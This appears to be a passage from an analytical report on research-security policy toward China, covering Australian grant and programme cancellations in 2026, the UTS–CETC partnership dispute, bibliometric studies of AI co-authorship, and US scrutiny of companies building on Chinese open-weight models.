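In *Unis take foreign interference risks seriously*, Laurenceson (2024) answered ASPI's warnings by pointing out that universities overwhelmingly do no research that the controls cover. That would also be true if the law covered critical technologies poorly.

Ministers now rely on more direct powers. The education minister can overrule the experts who assess applications to the Australian Research Council for security, defence or diplomatic reasons. Jason Clare used that power to stop 13 grants in May 2026, according to Asialink's *Weaving a cocoon to imprison itself*. The government gave no details of the grants, but *The Australian* reported that they involved drones, cyber security and alternative energy. WSWS (2026), a socialist news site hostile to the policy, quoted that report and plans to add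 research security to the national standards for universities and strengthen the terms of future grants.

In a letter that UTS (2026) quoted that April, the Education Department also told universities to apply security protections to individual researchers' collaborations as well as to formal agreements. Visa checks now limit cooperation too. In interviews published by UTS (2026) in March, people generally accepted that a state may screen visitors for security, but they complained about long waits and poor communication, which had disrupted research and strained families. The independent review that Kania proposed would check evidence and bias, but it wouldn't shorten the wait and could lengthen it.

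### The 2026 cancellations

In August 2026 Penny Wong, the foreign minister, cancelled a science college that ANU ran with Shandong University. Its students took three years of undergraduate classes in China before moving to Canberra. Sun (2026) reported that Brian Schmidt, a Nobel Prize-winning astronomer and former head of ANU, saw "almost no risk" in the college, which he said had no research capability.

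Julian Hill, the assistant minister for international education, pointed to the Pentagon's addition of Shandong University to the 1286 list in late July. Sun noted that the public evidence doesn't establish whether Wong would have acted without the listing. If the listing was decisive, an American rule about research funding led to the closure of an Australian teaching programme.

Wong also cancelled a University of Queensland project to develop painkillers from the toxins of the giant Australian stinging tree. The project was part of a scheme that Queensland and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had jointly funded since 2009. The worry was apparently that someone could use the research to make a weapon. The university replied that the proteins were not on Australia's list of controlled goods.

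Critics think officials now apply the idea of dual use to almost anything. Chris Cook, a retired engineering professor, told Sun about a Chinese doctoral student whose project on fighting bushfires with drones and AI ended after the student had arrived in Australia. Cook compared this to banning pen and paper because people can write bad things with them. The comparison is unfair to the government, since drones are much more useful to an army than pen and paper, but he is right that an objection to "drones and AI" is too broad to establish much about a particular project.

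Laurenceson, who now heads the institute at UTS where Sun is deputy director, wants officials to assess the project first. In Times Higher Education's *Australia ‘oversimplifies’ China research collaboration risks* (2025), he argued that having a defence laboratory at a university should not rule out work with its other departments. China contributed to at least 60 per cent of Australia's publications in eight of the country's ten top fields for globally cited articles, so a general retreat would do Australian research a lot of harm. He also cited an Australian Research Council investigation of 32 academics accused over links to the Thousand Talents Plan, which found no evidence of intellectual property theft or national security problems.

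The government's first reply is that the threat is large. Asialink quoted the head of ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, as calling China's theft of intellectual property and expertise the most sustained and sophisticated in history. The Department of Home Affairs warns that foreign spies seek dual-use as well as military technology. Joske had earlier argued in The Strategist that Australia should state clearly that strengthening the Chinese military is against Australian interests. A minister who accepts that principle may prefer to base decisions on a partner's military ties, because officials can check those more easily than they can predict how someone will use research.

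ASPI's case against Shandong University rests on its warning that the university has links to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which is part of China's nuclear weapons complex. Schmidt pointed out that the college did no research, but this answers only part of the concern, because ANU hoped some of the college's graduates would go on to postgraduate study, where they could join sensitive projects.

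Under the criteria in Kania's testimony, that prospect would justify checking the ties of students who applied for such projects. Closing an undergraduate college goes further than anything she proposed to Congress. The Queensland project had Chinese state funding, one of her grounds for review, but she asked for reviews only of strategic technologies, so a reviewer would first have had to explain why a painkiller counted as one.

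## How the report was received and what later data show

*Technological entanglement* seems to have attracted little published comment. Shephard Media reported its findings for defence readers, and OODA Loop, a security news site, called it "an interesting paper" and reprinted the abstract. Two researchers at UTS wrote the most substantial challenge to it, but they cite Kania only once and may be referring to another of her 2018 pieces on Chinese AI. Two later ASPI projects on Chinese military research had a much larger audience.

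### Joske's report and the Tracker

Joske's *Picking flowers, making honey*, which ASPI published on 30 October 2018, covers PLA scientists abroad in every field. He found that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 of them to foreign universities between 2007 and 2017, and that some had hidden their military background. The number of peer-reviewed papers from collaborations between PLA and foreign scientists had grown sevenfold in a decade, according to Times Higher Education's *Western universities urged to rethink Chinese military ties* (2018). The leading partner countries were the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Germany, so Laurenceson was right that such collaboration was not unique to Australia.

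One of Joske's cases was a doctoral student from NUDT who studied graphene at the University of Manchester and then returned to NUDT. A Chinese newspaper reported that he hoped to find uses for graphene in military AI and electromagnetic shielding. The article is good evidence of his intentions, but it doesn't establish whether he achieved them. Manchester replied that it followed all government rules on admissions.

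Steve Tsang, who directed the China Institute at SOAS in London, told Times Higher Education that universities accepting PLA scientists should understand that they were helping the Communist Party stay in power. Marijk van der Wende of Utrecht University agreed that universities "cannot be naive", but she wanted any restrictions to name particular facilities, technologies and individuals, which is close to Kania's view.

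The second project was *The China Defence Universities Tracker*, a public database that Kania, Joske and three colleagues produced and ASPI released in November 2019. It sorts 159 Chinese institutions by the risk that the military or security agencies could exploit a partnership with them. The "very high risk" category has 92 entries: 52 PLA institutions, 20 civilian universities, 12 defence conglomerates and 8 security or intelligence institutions.

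The database addresses a practical difficulty in Kania's argument, which is that foreigners often can't tell which civilian institutions do military work. Its researchers identified more than 160 defence laboratories in civilian universities. Many have English names that omit the word "defence", so a foreign professor could easily miss the connection. But the researchers found most of their evidence on Chinese university and government websites, so the system is less opaque than Kania's brief suggests, at least to people who read Chinese. A high rating in the database doesn't show that any particular partnership helped the PLA.

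By 2021 Kania thought American officials were misusing the idea of military-civil fusion. In an article that *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf* quotes, she and Lorand Laskai complained of myths about the strategy and wrote that the Trump administration had tried to ban TikTok partly because of the app's supposed role in it, with "scant evidence of national security harm". They still called the concerns about military-civil fusion legitimate and wrote that Chinese companies had on several occasions secretly passed sensitive foreign technology to the military.

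### Laurenceson and Zhou's challenge

Laurenceson and Zhou (2019), in *Cross-border neural networks*, objected that the debate over AI research with China rested mostly on case studies. They gave as examples Joske's work and "Kania (2018)", which has no entry in their reference list. They argued that hardly anyone had looked at the whole body of research from which the cases came, but did not dispute that particular cases deserved scrutiny.

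They began by counting Australian AI papers in InCites, a database of peer-reviewed research, from 2009 to 2018. A paper counted as Australian if at least one author worked at an Australian institution, and as joint work with China if another author worked at a Chinese one. In 2009 there were 96 joint papers, or 7.3 per cent of the Australian total. In 2018 there were 438, or 31.3 per cent. China's importance to Australia was much greater in AI than in science generally:

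| Australian publications | With a Chinese co-author | With an American co-author |
|---|---|---|
| All sciences, 2018 | about 15% | about 16% |
| AI, 2018 | 31.3% | 10.8% |
| All sciences, most-cited 1% in the world | 29.1% | 53.8% |
| AI, most-cited 1% in the world, 2017 | 52.1% | 21.9% |

The AI figures exclude Hong Kong; including it would raise China's share of the most-cited papers to nearly two-thirds. Australians contributed to only 3.3 per cent of China's AI papers in 2018. Laurenceson and Zhou concluded that Australian research would suffer badly without Chinese partners, while China would remain a leader in AI whatever Australia did. That is probably right, but Australians contributed to 10.2 per cent of China's most-cited AI papers, so they mattered more to China's best work than the overall figure suggests.

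To estimate how much of the joint research involved the PLA, Laurenceson and Zhou had to switch to Scopus, because InCites leaves out some PLA institutions. They searched for joint papers with the keyword "artificial intelligence", then repeated the search for authors at the institutions Joske had identified in 2018. The PLA's yearly share ranged from zero to 6.1 per cent, with no obvious upward trend. It was 3.2 per cent in 2018 (5 of 158 papers) and about 3 per cent over the whole decade (22 of 735).

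They warned that these were sample estimates. The single-keyword search found only 158 joint papers for 2018, compared with 438 in InCites, and the true share could be higher or lower. The number of PLA papers is certainly too low. Hamilton and Joske had counted 19 papers by Tao Dacheng with NUDT researchers, nearly as many as the search found for the whole country in ten years. Papers on computer vision, Tao's field, often don't use the words "artificial intelligence".

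Their more important caveat was that, because of military-civil fusion, a count limited to institutions with clear PLA affiliations may leave out other partners that matter for security. The Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University were among the five Chinese institutions that wrote the most AI papers with Australians. Neither is a PLA institution, but both belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of nominally civilian universities that spend about half their research money on defence. Together they had 190 joint papers with Australians over the decade, about 7 per cent of the total if none involved both universities.

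A broader definition can give a much higher share. *AI entanglements*, a study by the German think tank MERICS with funding from the German foreign ministry, looked at 36,951 AI papers that researchers in Europe and China wrote together between 2017 and 2022. It found that 16,386 of them, or 44 per cent, involved partners that the Chinese military controlled or that had close ties to it, including the Seven Sons. One study covers Europe and the other Australia, and they collected papers differently, but most of the gap between 3 and 44 per cent must come from the definition. The larger number includes a good deal of harmless work, but also a 2022 paper by a researcher at the German military's university and colleagues at a PLA university on extracting data from satellite and aerial images, which is one requirement for automated targeting.

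Laurenceson and Zhou worked at UTS, the university with the most at stake. By their own count, UTS researchers had written 701 AI papers with Chinese colleagues over the decade, more than a quarter of the Australian total and almost three times as many as second-placed Adelaide. Anyone with access to the databases can check these counts, but there is more reason to be careful with Laurenceson and Zhou's account of a dispute that directly involved UTS.

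### UTS and CETC

The dispute was about CETC, the defence conglomerate that had set up the command-and-control laboratory with Baidu. UTS formally partnered with CETC in April 2015. In 2017 they set up a joint research centre in Sydney, for which CETC would provide up to $20 million over five years, according to Electronics News' *Artificial Intelligence research venture between UTS and Chinese government*. Other reports valued the partnership at A$10 million. Hamilton wrote in The Conversation that he had met two of the university's deputy vice-chancellors that year to ask about the work, and that they dismissed his concerns.

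In May 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that a CETC subsidiary had supplied a surveillance system, including a police app, used against Muslims in Xinjiang. In July the ABC's *Four Corners* programme examined CETC's connection with the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), and media reports suggested that Australian AI research had improved the surveillance technology. UTS had already begun a review. Its reply to the programme, *UTS statement Four Corners* (2019), described CETC as a broad technology organisation with about 140,000 employees and research partners in more than 100 countries.

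The University of Technology Sydney's *UTS CETC review* (2019) covered five projects. Three were about high-speed wireless technology, one was about indoor robot navigation, and one, Project 3, was about analysing public security video to identify dangerous goods, terrorists and emergencies. Project 3 began in March 2018, and Human Rights Watch had found that the Xinjiang system was in place before February, so the university concluded that the project could not have contributed to it. The university also concluded that all five projects were basic research. CETC assured UTS that it had not used the results in any product.

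The dates are good evidence against the allegation about the existing system. They don't show what CETC might do with the video research later, and UTS decided to stop Project 3 because of "current concerns about potential future use". It planned to finish one wireless project and the robot project by the end of September, and to end the other two wireless projects early because of delays in the Defence Department's export control assessment.

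According to Laurenceson and Zhou, *Four Corners* gave a different explanation, reporting that UTS had abandoned two projects because the Defence Department had raised concerns. Both accounts could be true, since officials with doubts about a project may take longer to assess it, but the university mentioned only the delays. It had also classed all the wireless projects as "not controversial", including the two that Defence was still assessing. Laurenceson and Zhou wrote that UTS had submitted all its CETC projects for approval, but the university had written only that it did so "where required". In the Australian Department of Defence's *FOI 038/19/20 Statement of Reasons under the Freedom of Information Act*, an official identified 29 documents relating to the submitted projects.

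The contract gave critics stronger grounds for concern than the Xinjiang allegation did. The South China Morning Post's *China’s tech rise poses security and human rights dilemma for Australian universities* reported on a copy the newspaper had obtained under freedom of information law. James Leibold, who studies surveillance in Xinjiang, pointed out that the contract gave CETC full ownership of the intellectual property and let a CETC vice-president head the board that set research priorities. Joske objected that UTS had agreed to train CETC's staff. UTS replied that the arrangement was normal and that the board had never met. This reply doesn't address who owns the results, and owning them gives a partner more than it could get from the published papers. Four years after the partnership began, UTS also admitted in its review that CETC's ownership, structure and governance were opaque.

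ASPI had weaker evidence in October 2019, when it published a report claiming that the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) had set up a joint AI laboratory with another Chinese company, Haiyun Data. Its source was an article on a Chinese website. In its *Statement Four Corners 9 October 2019* (2019), UTS called the article "a complete misrepresentation" and described a single project on recognising handwritten Chinese characters. Kania also relied on Chinese announcements for several of the joint laboratories in her report, and companies have a motive to exaggerate their links with foreign universities.

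### Research ties since 2018

ASPI has measured research across 74 critical technologies, of which AI is only a part. In 2016, nearly half of China's international collaborations in these fields involved American scientists. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, which used data up to 2024, reported that the share had fallen to slightly more than a quarter. The United States was still China's largest partner, but the volume of their joint research peaked in 2019.

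Total research output grew fivefold between 2005 and 2024, so ASPI also calculated "collaboration intensity", which is the weighted number of joint papers divided by the square root of the product of the two countries' outputs. A joint paper counts for less if it also has authors from other countries. If both countries' outputs and their number of joint papers double, the intensity stays the same. By this measure, collaboration between the United States and China is gradually returning to its 2005 level.

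ASPI gives much of the credit to government policy, above all the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that began in November 2018 and mainly prosecuted academics who had not disclosed their Chinese ties. The timing fits, but the Covid-19 pandemic began soon afterwards and also disrupted research travel. In 2021, Kania and Joe McReynolds supported the China Initiative's core mission but wanted the government to rebuild the programme. Australian Research Council funding for projects with collaborators in China, again in all fields, fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024.

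The figures for AI alone are more mixed. According to MERICS, American and Chinese researchers wrote 64,325 AI papers together between 2010 and 2021, nearly three times as many as American and British researchers did. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford figures showing that the yearly number roughly quadrupled over that period but grew by only 2.1 per cent in its final year. It also found that the international share of machine learning papers fell between 2020 and 2024, and linked the fall to a decline in joint work between the United States and China.

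Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, found signs that the separation began much earlier. They compared collaboration in nearly 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 with a model that kept each country's typical number of partners and joint papers but otherwise distributed the links at random. American and Chinese researchers wrote more and more papers together, but fewer than the model predicted, and the gap had been growing since the 2000s. This is a demanding standard, because the model predicts a great deal of joint work between the two largest producers of AI research. Still, the trend began well before the China Initiative, so American restrictions can't be the whole explanation. Australia, meanwhile, moved closer to China.

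Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to 2025 using 1.4 million AI papers. Zhang works at the same UTS institute as Laurenceson. She and her colleagues placed the peak of collaboration in 2017–2021 and called the years since 2022 a period of "strategic bifurcation". China now publishes the most, while the United States keeps more influence over the structure of the network. The team attributes the change increasingly to political intervention and industrial strategy.

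The countries still work together on AI. China was the leading AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the European Union in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*. Chinese partners also contribute more than they did when Kania wrote. Of the joint European papers that MERICS studied, about half named a funder, and 80 per cent of those had Chinese funding. Laurenceson has called the assumption that China lags behind Australia and its AUKUS partners in science "hopelessly outdated".

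### American companies and Chinese models

Some American companies now build products on Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download the models, modify them and run them on their own computers. Kania's brief was mainly about technology moving from democracies to China, but these models move in the opposite direction, and companies can use them without partnering with their developers.

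In April 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees opened an investigation, starting with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere had reportedly built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Moonshot faced accusations of distilling American systems, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If both accounts are right, some American technology went to China and came back in an American product without involving a joint laboratory or a visiting student.

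In a letter to the delivery company DoorDash, released as the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairs acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheaper and easier to customise. Three months earlier the committee had been harsher, stating in *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) that Airbnb's and Anysphere's decisions to build on Chinese models "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day".
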